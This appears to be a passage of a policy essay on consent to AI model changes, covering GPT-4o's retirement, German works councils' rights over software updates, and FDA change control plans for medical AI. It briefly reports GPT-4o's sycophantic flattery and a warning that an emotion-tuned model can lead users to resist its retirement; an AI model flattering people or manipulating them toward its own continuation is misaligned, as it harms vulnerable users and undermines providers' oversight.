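*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too sweeping, because a writer whose method stops working has lost something practical. OpenAI itself accepted that some users needed more time to move their creative work.

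### OpenAI's case for retiring the model

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth and creative support that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said retiring the model would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

The 0.1% figure could still represent many people. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. OpenAI did not say whether the figure was a share of all users or only of those who could select GPT-4o, a group that excluded free users.

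But cost limits how many models a provider can keep available. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A provider that never retired a model would also have less computing power for new ones.

There was also a safety case for replacing GPT-4o. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared answers from an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI picked hard examples and set the standard for a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the differences are large in all three categories.

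They are weaker evidence for the abrupt switch in August. On OpenAI's automated tests, the GPT-5 version of 15 August met the company's standard in only 27% of difficult mental-health conversations and 50% of conversations about emotional reliance. The October update scored 92% and 97%. So OpenAI moved people off GPT-4o well before it had a replacement it considered good at these conversations.

OpenAI also did not give safety as a reason in January. It had kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for six months and it left the model in the API, so it did not act as though it thought GPT-4o was too dangerous for informed adults to use.

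### Should people be able to keep a model that may harm them?

Users attached to a model have a decent argument against its removal. They bear most of the risk themselves, many describe real benefits, and the Replika episode suggests that taking a companion away can also cause distress. Removing a model to protect them is hard to justify without weighing the harm this prevents against the harm it causes.

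GPT-4o's appeal and its fault may be the same thing. OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 was an extreme form of the agreeableness that people liked. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the people at greatest risk may be the most eager to keep it, and their agreement would be poor evidence that keeping it is good for them.

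That worry applies to some users, but it would be unfair to assume it applies to all of them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The figure covers every model, so the share could well be higher among people who deliberately chose GPT-4o. But preferring GPT-4o, as a novelist might for its prose, doesn't mean that a user is impaired.

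Consent normally protects people from having something done to them. A patient can refuse an operation but cannot make a surgeon perform one that the surgeon considers harmful. A user who wants GPT-4o kept is asking OpenAI to go on running it, so refusing an update does not by itself oblige OpenAI to provide the old version forever.

The weight the refusal deserves depends on why the provider wants the change. If the reason is cost, users can offer to pay, and the provider can set a price. If the reason is safety, the provider should have to publish its evidence, and a company with strong evidence of serious harm should be free to withdraw the model even from people who would sign a waiver. In cases between these, adults could keep the old model after reading a plain account of its known faults, with a safer model used in emergencies. OpenAI came fairly close to this in the autumn of 2025,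 but it did not put a clear notice on every switched message, and its router also switched messages that expressed ordinary feelings.

### The remedies companies have tried

Advance notice is the easiest remedy to provide. With enough notice, people can save their conversations, adjust their work or test a replacement. Some protesters mainly resented having had no chance to say goodbye.

Continued access helps most, because it gives people what they asked for. Luka offered it to existing customers and OpenAI to paying ones. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paid users of its chatbot and, by request, through the API. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users loved it, and has not promised the same for other models. Each company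 decided who could keep what, and OpenAI and Anthropic limited continued access to people who paid.

The API was a less reliable way to keep using GPT-4o than it appeared. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the alias for the version used in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. Wu found that, as of August, the most recent fixed snapshot dated from November 2024. People attached to the GPT-4o of mid-2025 could therefore get an older version, but not the one they knew.

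OpenAI's preferred substitute for a retired model is personality settings. Users can pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. This probably satisfies people who mainly disliked a cold tone, but it cannot reproduce everything a user had learned to expect from a particular model. The new models don't last long either. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and one other model, then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

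Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised this as more than he had seen from other AI companies, but noted that it left the problem of access to old models largely unsolved. People who miss a retired model can use it again only if the company decides to run it.

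Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses, on the speculative premise that models might have interests of their own. It made no similar commitment to interview users. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses in the pilot interview included a request for more support for people who had come to value a particular model, and the company published a page of advice for them.

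## German works councils and changes to monitoring software

GPT-4o's users could protest, but no organisation had the power to negotiate with OpenAI for them. Many employees in Germany can negotiate with their employer through a works council (Betriebsrat), which the staff of a workplace elect. The employer needs the council's agreement for certain decisions. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz), these include decisions about technology that can monitor staff. This is one of the few legal provisions that already require collective consent to ordinary software.

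Staff can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees entitled to vote. A company with several sites can also have a central works council for matters that affect more than one of them, and a corporate group can have a group works council.

### From proposal to agreement

A company that wants software to transcribe its customer service calls must inform the council while it is still planning the change, under section 90 of the Act. Since 2021, that section has expressly mentioned AI. Section 80(2) entitles the council to the documents it needs. According to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), that entitlement lasts throughout the project.

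The two sides then negotiate, and might discuss who can read the transcripts, when the company must delete them and whether a supervisor may bring them up in an appraisal. If they reach a deal, they sign a works agreement, which applies directly to every employee it covers, including those who dislike it. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) explains, however, that the agreement's rules on monitoring software stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

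If talks fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle). The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members and jointly appoint a neutral chair, whose vote breaks a deadlock. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. The council can therefore delay the software and win conditions, but it has no permanent veto.

An employer that goes ahead without the works council risks an injunction. Covington notes that a labour court can stop a rollout, or suspend a system already in use, until the employer has completed the procedure. Employees may also be free to ignore instructions based on the system. In 2017 the Nuremberg Landesarbeitsgericht, a regional labour court, ordered an employer to withdraw a formal warning given to an employee for refusing to use a shared Outlook calendar. The employer had set up the calendar without involving the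 works council.

A council's silence does not count as agreement, so the employer cannot rely on deemed consent.

### How "intended to monitor" came to mean "able to monitor"

The Act covers the introduction and use of technical equipment "intended to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees", in the translation that the law firm GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* (2024) uses. The Federal Labour Court applies this phrase well beyond obvious cases such as time clocks and cameras. Equipment qualifies if it is objectively suitable for collecting and recording information about employees' behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intends. This broad reading is understandable, since data that a company stores for a harmless reason can be used for another purpose later.

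Courts have applied the Act even to ordinary office software. In April 2018 the regional labour court in Hamm held that it covered an attendance list kept in Microsoft Excel. According to the law firm Luther, Excel's sum function was enough to make the program capable of processing performance data. On 23 October 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to hear an appeal. It considered the law settled and saw no exemption for minor or everyday programs.

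The Office 365 decision of 8 March 2022 is probably the most cited ruling in this area, and lawyers often cite it for more than it decided. A company wanted to run Microsoft's package at all its sites from a single central account. Its central works council had agreed in 2019, but the council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees argued that the decision belonged to it. Both sides accepted that Office 365 could monitor staff, according to the Federal Labour Court's published ruling, *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2022). They disagreed about which council had to consent. The court chose the central one, because a central administrator could track when any user at any site was online.

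In the headset case of 16 July 2024, a clothing retailer had given shop staff headsets to talk to one another. Managers could listen in, but the system recorded nothing. The court held that the right still applied, because staff who know that a manager may be listening are under constant pressure. Here too, the central works council was the one entitled to negotiate.

GÖRG concludes that basically any IT system falls under section 87(1) no. 6, since nearly all log who used them and when. That is a fair summary for the introduction of a new system, but it does not settle what happens when a system already in use changes.

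### When an update reopens the matter

The Act mentions introduction and use but not updates, and none of the Excel, Office 365 and headset cases was about an update. The rule for updates has to come from the reasoning in these and similar cases.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht treats the introduction and use of a system as a single, inseparable matter, so the works council's right continues after the launch. Covington adds that a council elected after the software arrived can still demand negotiations over it.

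Courts have also decided cases on the basis of a single function. When a cinema company opened a Twitter account, the labour court of first instance found no monitoring. According to the law firm CMS's *Brennpunkt Digitalisierung und Mitbestimmung*, the regional labour court in Hamburg disagreed because members of the public could use the reply function to comment on employees. In the calendar case, the regional labour court in Nuremberg considered what the new software made possible and found it irrelevant that the employer had already been using the same computers for other things.

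An update should need the works council's fresh agreement if it gives the employer a new way to collect or evaluate information about identifiable employees, unless the existing works agreement already allows this. The council would not have a right to approve every update.

A bug fix normally falls outside the rule. If a patch stops the transcription software from crashing, the employer learns nothing more about anyone.

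The works council's right of co-determination covers a new function that can record employees' behaviour or performance. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can write the minutes of a Teams meeting. The minutes show who said what, even to people who missed the meeting. A company that had agreed rules for Teams before this function existed would need to negotiate with the works council again before switching it on.

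A new model behind an unchanged function is harder to classify. If the transcription software gets a newer model that only makes fewer spelling mistakes, the update is much like a bug fix. But if the newer model can also reliably tell speakers apart, which the old one could not, the software can now attribute remarks to individuals, even though the button and its label are the same. Under the suitability test this should count as a change in monitoring, but an employer that reads only the list of new functions would miss it.

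### Sorting updates in advance

Works councils cannot keep up with modern software by negotiating each change separately. Bargmann (2023), in *IT mitbestimmen in dynamischen Unternehmenswelten*, describes how vendors have replaced occasional new versions with a steady stream of changes that they install themselves, typically with two larger releases a year for each application. The final contents of a release become clear only a few weeks beforehand. The vendor sends the details to the customer's IT administrators, so the personnel department, which used to inform the council, may not have them. The council has rights only against the employer, although the vendor makes the changes.

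Many companies have responded with framework agreements, which set general rules for all software and reserve negotiation for the exceptions. Heidelberg University Hospital has a simple version. *Rechte/Beteiligung des Betriebsrats*, an annex to its works agreement, requires the hospital to inform the council before every change of release. If the release brings new applications, the full co-determination procedure applies.

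Deutsche Telekom has gone further and lets a system go live without a separate decision if it follows the framework's rules. Since 2021, the department that wants a system has filled in a short profile stating what it is for and whether it follows those rules. Before that, the IT committee of the group works council, which handles up to 150 items per meeting, had six weeks to examine a thick file for each item. Some council members doubted that they could trust management's word. Bargmann reports that they accepted the arrangement only because it came with a veto and an escalation procedure, which can end with Telekom removing the disputed functions.

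The council's training material lists changes it considers non-critical, including new versions that leave the functions or the data processing unchanged, and changes with no effect on employees. A separate Telekom agreement covers collaboration tools that the vendor updates on its own schedule. If an update arrives too quickly for the normal procedure, staff may keep using the tool provisionally under the framework's rules while the two sides immediately settle any new function. If they cannot agree, the result may be a temporary block, a technical fix or switching the tool off.

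The table applies these rules to the three kinds of change. The entries for a new model are inferences, because neither agreement mentions that case.

| Change | Section 87(1) no. 6 | Heidelberg hospital | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | No new agreement | Notice, if it comes as a new release | Uncritical |
| New function that can record behaviour | New agreement, unless an existing one allows it | Notice, and the full procedure for a new application | Negotiation at once, with provisional use |
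| New model, same function | Depends on whether it can reveal more about staff | Notice, if it comes as a new release | Could pass as uncritical unless someone spots an effect on staff |

The model agreement on AI that Ranft and Wannöffel published at Ruhr University Bochum sorts AI systems, rather than updates, into four risk classes. A joint commission, made up of two members each from the employer and the works council plus the data protection officer, helps place each system in a class before it goes into use. High-risk systems get particular scrutiny over whether they need their own agreement. From the second class upwards, the company can first run a trial of up to three months, which both sides can extend once.

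Under the Bochum text, the employer's contracts with AI vendors must also ensure that the vendor documents every modification and update. The employer must tell the council in advance about all changes to processes, and may offer new training after a substantial change to a system. These clauses could produce a good record of changes, but they contain no rule for which updates need a new decision.

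In a joint manifesto of 2022, Telekom's management and group works council said that AI systems keep changing in use, so a single decision at their introduction cannot regulate them. At Telekom's customer service subsidiary, a board with equal numbers from both sides meets every four weeks. It can revisit the risk rating of an AI system that is already running, even if the vendor has announced no new function.

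### Worked example: Teams and the office Wi-Fi

In 2025 Microsoft announced that Teams, its program for chat and meetings, would be able to detect when an employee's computer joined the company's Wi-Fi, automatically update the person's work location, and show colleagues which building they were in. Microsoft planned the release for December 2025 but later postponed it to 2026. According to its product roadmap, the function is off by default. An administrator decides whether to enable it, and employees then have to opt in.

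A hypothetical German company has five sites, one central Microsoft account and a works agreement on Teams from 2022. An update to Teams adds a function rather than fixing a bug. Teams could already show whether someone was online, but now it could also show whether they had come to the office, which is information about behaviour. Under the suitability test, the company's purpose does not matter, even if it only wants to help colleagues find each other for lunch.

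The company needs the works council's agreement before the administrator enables the location function. An employer has hardly introduced a function that it keeps switched off, though one could argue that the council's right arises earlier, when the new code reaches the company's computers, because the software can then locate people. A careful council would ask for a written promise that the function will stay off.

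Under the Office 365 decision, the central works council would probably be the one to negotiate, because one administrator controls all five sites. It might accept the function on condition that Teams keeps no history of locations and that managers don't use the function to enforce office days. Employees' individual opt-in would not replace this agreement, but it would still be a useful extra safeguard.

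If the talks fail, the function stays off until the conciliation committee decides, and the rest of Teams keeps working. This is easy only because Microsoft leaves the function off by default. If the update had switched it on, the company could have been in breach of the Act as soon as the update arrived. An administrator would have had to notice and turn the function off, or the company would have needed a rule on provisional use like Telekom's.

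### Where the right stops

The council's right depends on the employer having some access to the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled on a case in which a company let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser and published guidelines on the intranet. Employees used private accounts and paid any costs themselves. The group works council asked for an injunction and lost, because the employer had not installed ChatGPT and could not see what the accounts recorded. An existing company agreement already covered the traces left in the browser. If OpenAI changes the model behind such accounts, the employees are in the same position as any other ChatGPT user. The council's right could apply to a company account that lets an administrator see how staff use the tool.

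The right is also limited to monitoring. The regional labour court in Hesse held in December 2024 that section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council no say over data protection as such. The council may check that the employer obeys data protection law, but it cannot demand a works agreement on how the employer does so. Employers had wanted this clarified. CMS complain that councils often use talks about monitoring to carry out a full privacy review or to raise fears about job losses.

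Finally, works councils exist only where employees have elected them, and most private-sector employees in Germany don't have one. Between 2020 and 2022, employers obstructed or tried to obstruct 21.2% of first-time council elections and attempts to set up new councils, according to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*.

Having a works council doesn't guarantee rules on AI. Ranft and Wannöffel cite surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, in which the share of companies with an IT agreement that also covers AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. The share with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 2% to 13%. In about half of the workplaces surveyed, management did not regularly involve the council when introducing AI.

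### Employers want a narrower right, and unions a stronger one

Employers complain mostly about delay. The head of the IT committee on Telekom's group works council told Bargmann that the company's own developers had come to see the council as a last-minute obstacle. BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, told the German parliament that programs, updates and upgrades were overrunning every company. It asked for a law stating that software's mere suitability for monitoring is not enough to trigger the works council's right of co-determination. Bitkom (2023), the digital industry's association, wants to limit that right to cases in which employers actually use data to monitor staff, and considers AI sufficiently covered by existing rules.

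Employers can cite the Federal Administrative Court, another of Germany's highest courts. It decides such disputes for the public sector, where staff councils have nearly identical rights. On 4 May 2023 it ruled on social media pages run by the national pension insurer and a university hospital. Visitors could post comments about employees, much as they could on the Facebook page for which the Federal Labour Court had upheld co-determination in 2016. The administrative judges asked whether enough data about staff was likely to accumulate to put them under real "monitoring pressure". They saw too little sign of this and found no right to co-determination. The law firm GÖRG points out that under this test an employer could avoid co-determination by taking precautions against such pressure.

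The narrower test would make little difference to the Teams function, which could report on every employee every working day. It would matter more for Excel lists and routine log files, where employers' complaints are most persuasive. But the test is also harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how much data an update will generate before anyone has used it. An employer could easily decide that the update puts too little pressure on employees to need the works council's consent, and never ask for it.

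Unions and several state governments want to strengthen the councils. Florian Haggenmiller of the union ver.di told Bargmann that co-determination is a sham unless councils get transparency and a real chance to change things. After the Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT, six states persuaded the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to call for secure participation rights over employee data, particularly where companies use AI. According to heise online, the Bundesrat argued that digitalisation had left councils without an effective role in some key business decisions. Its resolution does not bind the federal government.

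Telekom sped up the process while its works council kept its veto, which suggests that part of the delay comes from the procedure and not from the right itself. However, Telekom is a very large employer with a long tradition of cooperation, and a council of five volunteers in a machine factory could not easily copy its system.

As of July 2026, the government had sided mainly with employers on how quickly AI can be introduced at work. In its "Program for Growth and Employment", the coalition aims to make this easier and faster while respecting co-determination. Covington expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals, which may include changes to the Act.

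### A harsher model that records nothing new

The call centre's software could also rate each employee's politeness from 1 to 5, with the works council's agreement. The vendor might then switch to a new language model that gives brisk but correct employees a 3 instead of the 4 they got from the old one. The software would still record the same calls and store the same kind of score in the same place.

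This is value drift, and section 87(1) no. 6 would probably not cover it, because the employer could already rate its staff's politeness and can't now do so any more closely. The council's best reply is that evaluating data is itself a form of monitoring. In the 1984 decision that BVAU blame for the suitability test, technicians filled in reports by hand and a computer turned them into statements about their performance. The court held that this processing was enough to count as monitoring. On that reasoning, a new way of turning calls into scores might count as a new use. But the scores are still of the kind that the council accepted, and a court could well reject the argument for that reason.

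Section 94(2) fits the case better because it covers the standard of judgement rather than the data. It requires the council's agreement to general principles for assessing staff, and Covington apply it to assessment by AI. If employer and council had agreed not to deduct points for briskness, the new model would break that rule. But the vendor changed the scores by changing the model's weights, and may never have written a standard down.

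Section 95 gives the works council a say over selection guidelines for hiring, transfers, regrading and dismissals. Since 2021 it has expressly covered guidelines that an employer uses AI to draw up. According to Covington, a tool that filters employees for redundancy could fall under the section, while a general assistant that summarises documents typically would not. If an update made a model stricter about whom to dismiss, it would raise the same problem as the politeness scores, but employees could lose their jobs as a result.

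A works agreement can close much of this gap. It could tie the council's consent to a named model snapshot and require the employer to rescore, say, 200 old calls before any switch. If more than a few ratings changed, the employer would need the council's consent again. The council could also have an outside expert help it read the results at the employer's expense, since section 80(3) treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. A temporary agreement would work too. CMS suggests that the employer and council first tolerate an AI system for a fixed period, with audit rights for the council, and then negotiate a permanent agreement.

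Some councils avoid the problem by keeping AI away from such judgements. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024) report in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* that the central works council at the German company of the chemicals maker DuPont barred AI in the personnel system Workday. The Bochum model agreement forbids using data from AI systems to monitor or appraise individuals. At IBM in Germany, a plan to let AI suggest pay rises led the group works council to negotiate a framework agreement for all AI. One of the council's central demands was that a human must make the final decision.

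That last safeguard is weaker against drift than it sounds, because a manager who sees one employee's score of 3 can't tell that the old model would have given a 4. Similarly, people who rated single answers from GPT-4o could not see how much more it flattered everyone than before.

This also depends on someone knowing that the model has changed. The Bochum agreement would oblige the vendor to document the change, and it lets employees report implausible results. But if the vendor rents the model through an alias, it may not know about the change, and then the employer has no change to report to the council.

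## Pre-approved changes to medical AI at the FDA

Patients have no equivalent of a works council to negotiate over the software hospitals use on them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on their behalf whether a medical device may go on sale. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA can authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking the FDA again. Neither the FDA nor the manufacturer asks patients for consent.

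### When a change needs a new submission

A medical device can reach the US market by three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Many others need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the "predicate". The De Novo route is for new kinds of lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

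The FDA's guidance on AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out when a manufacturer must make a new submission before changing an authorised device. For a device with 510(k) clearance, this applies to any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and to any major change to the intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

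Whether a change needs FDA review depends on the effect it could have, whichever part of the software it touches. Raising the threshold for an alarm could require review even if the model's weights stay the same. But the manufacturer first judges whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is not, it records the change in its own files and, for PMA devices, also mentions it in a periodic report.

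This procedure suits devices that rarely change, but it is slow for AI software that could improve every few months by learning from new patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to a 2019 FDA paper. Congress gave these plans a clear legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The plan must keep the device within its intended use. The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance.

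The FDA finalised its guidance on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the reissue removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order. The substance seems unchanged. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, decision flow and six example devices in the August version, and manufacturers still have to assess bias.

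The FDA has published nothing newer on PCCPs for AI. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised a document on how other countries could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

PCCPs are optional, as FDA staff stressed to manufacturers in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance isn't binding either. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

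### What goes into a plan

The FDA recommends three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include better accuracy after retraining, compatibility with more cameras, or better results for a group of patients about whom there used to be little data. The description also states how often updates will come, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider devices that keep learning while in use, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such a device can change itself.

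The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Data management means deciding where new data will come from and whether it represents the patients the device is for. The manufacturer "sequesters" the test data, keeping it from the people developing the model, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the test cases. The test data should also generally come from different hospitals than the training data, so that a model can't score well by learning the quirks of one hospital's equipment. Developers who reuse a test set gradually learn what scores well on it, and the FDA asks how the manufacturer will guard against this.

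The retraining section identifies which parts of the software can change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a change in the patients the device is used on.

Performance evaluation is the part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that does most to catch regressions. For each planned change, the manufacturer chooses the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has an updated model to test. By contrast, OpenAI decided how to weigh favourable scores against experts' unease about its April 2025 GPT-4o update only after it had seen both. A manufacturer with a PCCP cannot excuse a failed criterion by pointing to a good result elsewhere. It must also check aspects of performance that the change was not supposed to affect.

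The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a plan allows a loss of 3 percentage points in the share of emergencies detected, three updates could each lose 2 points and pass a comparison with the previous version, yet leave the device 6 points worse than the original. The second update would already fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would be 4 points. Congress wrote a similar safeguard into section 515C for 510(k) devices. If the predicate has changed under a PCCP, a new device must match the version from before those changes. An updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

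If an update fails testing and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded a corrupted file. But because the manufacturer investigates its own failure, it has some room to make excuses.

Update procedures cover installation, messages to users and monitoring after release. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for a rollback.

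The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and then of all the changes together. This would have been useful for GPT-4o, where several changes that had each looked beneficial caused problems when combined. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes and can only predict how they will interact, so the protocol also includes tests of the whole device, both after each change and for the combined changes.

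### One update to a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies.

The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented. The original device has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90% of emergencies. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms and allows sensitivity to drop by at most 3 percentage points (the non-inferiority margin).

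The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 emergencies that the developers have never seen. The new version detects 890 of them, or 89%. Because another 1,000 cases might have given a slightly different result, the manufacturer checks the lower end of the 95% confidence interval:

0.89 − 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 0.871

This is just above the limit of 0.87, so the update passes if we treat the original's 90% as exact. If the manufacturer had tested the update on only 200 emergencies and again found 89%, the lower end would have been about 0.847 and the update would have failed. A company therefore can't get a doubtful version through by testing it on very few patients.

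False alarms have also fallen significantly. The manufacturer now goes through the FDA's decision flow, checking first that the plan lists this change, then that it followed the plan's methods and met its specifications. Both are true, so it can release the update without a new submission. It records the change and its analysis in its quality system, revises the labelling and informs users.

Small differences would have changed the outcome:

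| What happens instead | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls below the limit | The change is in the plan but fails its criteria | The manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update |
| The manufacturer changes how it decides which emergencies were real | The change is in the plan but the method is not | New submission |
| The new model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | The change is not in the plan | New submission |

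The case of the changed method adapts the FDA's example of ventilator software. The software's manufacturer had to switch to a different "reference standard", the best available account of each patient's true condition, which is used to score the model in testing. A more lenient standard could make a worse model look better.

The case of the model that predicts instability comes from the FDA. Like the transcription software that learned to tell speakers apart, the model gained an ability while its main scores stayed the same. In the FDA's account, the manufacturer noticed the ability and wanted to make a claim about it. If the manufacturer hadn't noticed, it could probably have released the same model as a routine update.

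The plan's test could also miss regressions that affect particular patients. The original detected 900 of the 1,000 emergencies. The new version's 890 might include 30 that the original missed, so it would miss 40 that the original caught. These negative flips are 4.4% of the emergencies that the original caught (40/900), yet the update passed the test. If those 40 patients share a rare heart condition, the update has made the device much worse for them. The FDA asks manufacturers to test high-risk subgroups, but this only helps patients in subgroups that someone has thought to test.

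### Who hears about a change

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in a device's labelling that it contains machine learning and has an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). After an update, they should revise the labelling to describe what changed, how the device now performs and the evidence for the change. They might also give users new instructions, release notes or a version history. The FDA also wants manufacturers to explain any differences in performance and to consider how they will disclose known biases. By contrast, OpenAI's notes on changes of tone listed improvements and hardly any drawbacks.

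The FDA may learn of an update later than users do. The last step in its decision flow is for the manufacturer to record the change in its own files. If the manufacturer makes another submission for the same device, that submission should include a summary of the changes already made under the plan.

The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before they install an update, and whether they can opt out. These users are mostly clinicians and hospitals, so any right to refuse would usually belong to the hospital, and patients might be the last to learn of the update.

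The FDA comes closest to involving patients when it prompts manufacturers to consider whether they will run earlier patients' data through the updated model, if they can, and tell anyone whose result would now differ in a medically important way. This is a good question, since an update that corrects a fault also shows that some past results were wrong. But it is only a prompt, and it concerns telling patients afterwards. Patients whose care later depends on the new version do not have to consent to it, though people who take part in a study to test it may have to consent as research participants.

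Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined how manufacturers use PCCPs. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, summarises their results. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers then looked for four elements in the public information about each plan.

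| Element | Share of plans that publicly reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

About a quarter of the plans therefore gave the public no indication of how users would learn of a change. The full plans, parts of which manufacturers can keep confidential, may well contain more information.

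Among the devices with a public notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a message in the device's interface, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. Just over half used at least two methods. Revised instructions inform users only if they reread them, so a message on the screen seems much more likely to reach a nurse on a night shift.

### Little evidence on whether plans stop bad updates

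Dabek and colleagues regard the low use of PCCPs as a missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Manufacturers of the other 751 devices can still make a new submission for each significant change or leave the device as it is, so the low use of PCCPs does not show that these devices are changing without supervision.

It is harder to tell whether PCCPs have prevented harm. The FDA expects manufacturers to record failed updates but does not ask them to publish those records, so there may be no public record when a plan stops a bad update. There may also be none when OpenAI cancels a launch. Published evidence of manufacturers catching faults after release through the monitoring in their plans also appears to be lacking.

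At least one published update, to Fibresolve, has met the requirements of its pre-approved plan. Fibresolve is AI software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the plan held the new version to the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. A company can evidently carry out these steps, but one successful update is little evidence of how often they would stop a bad one.

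### Deciding on patients' behalf

Asking each intensive care patient to approve an update would be impractical. Many are unconscious, and a ward would struggle to run one version of its alarm software for patients who agreed and another for those who refused. The FDA can reject a change for all of them, including those who would have agreed without reading the explanation.

But under a PCCP, the FDA approves the test in advance and need not see the result before the update reaches patients. The manufacturer must still produce the evidence an ordinary submission would require, but keeps it on file instead of submitting it. This is faster, but it makes patients more dependent on honest testing and competent inspection. In 2025 The FDA Group cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica which found that the FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the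 Trump administration.

The patient monitor's 3-point margin also involves a value judgement about how many more missed emergencies are acceptable. Nurses who hear constant false alarms may start to ignore them, so a quieter device could save lives even if it misses slightly more emergencies. A patient might well choose a different margin from a hospital manager. The manufacturer proposes the margin, and the FDA accepts it or asks for changes.

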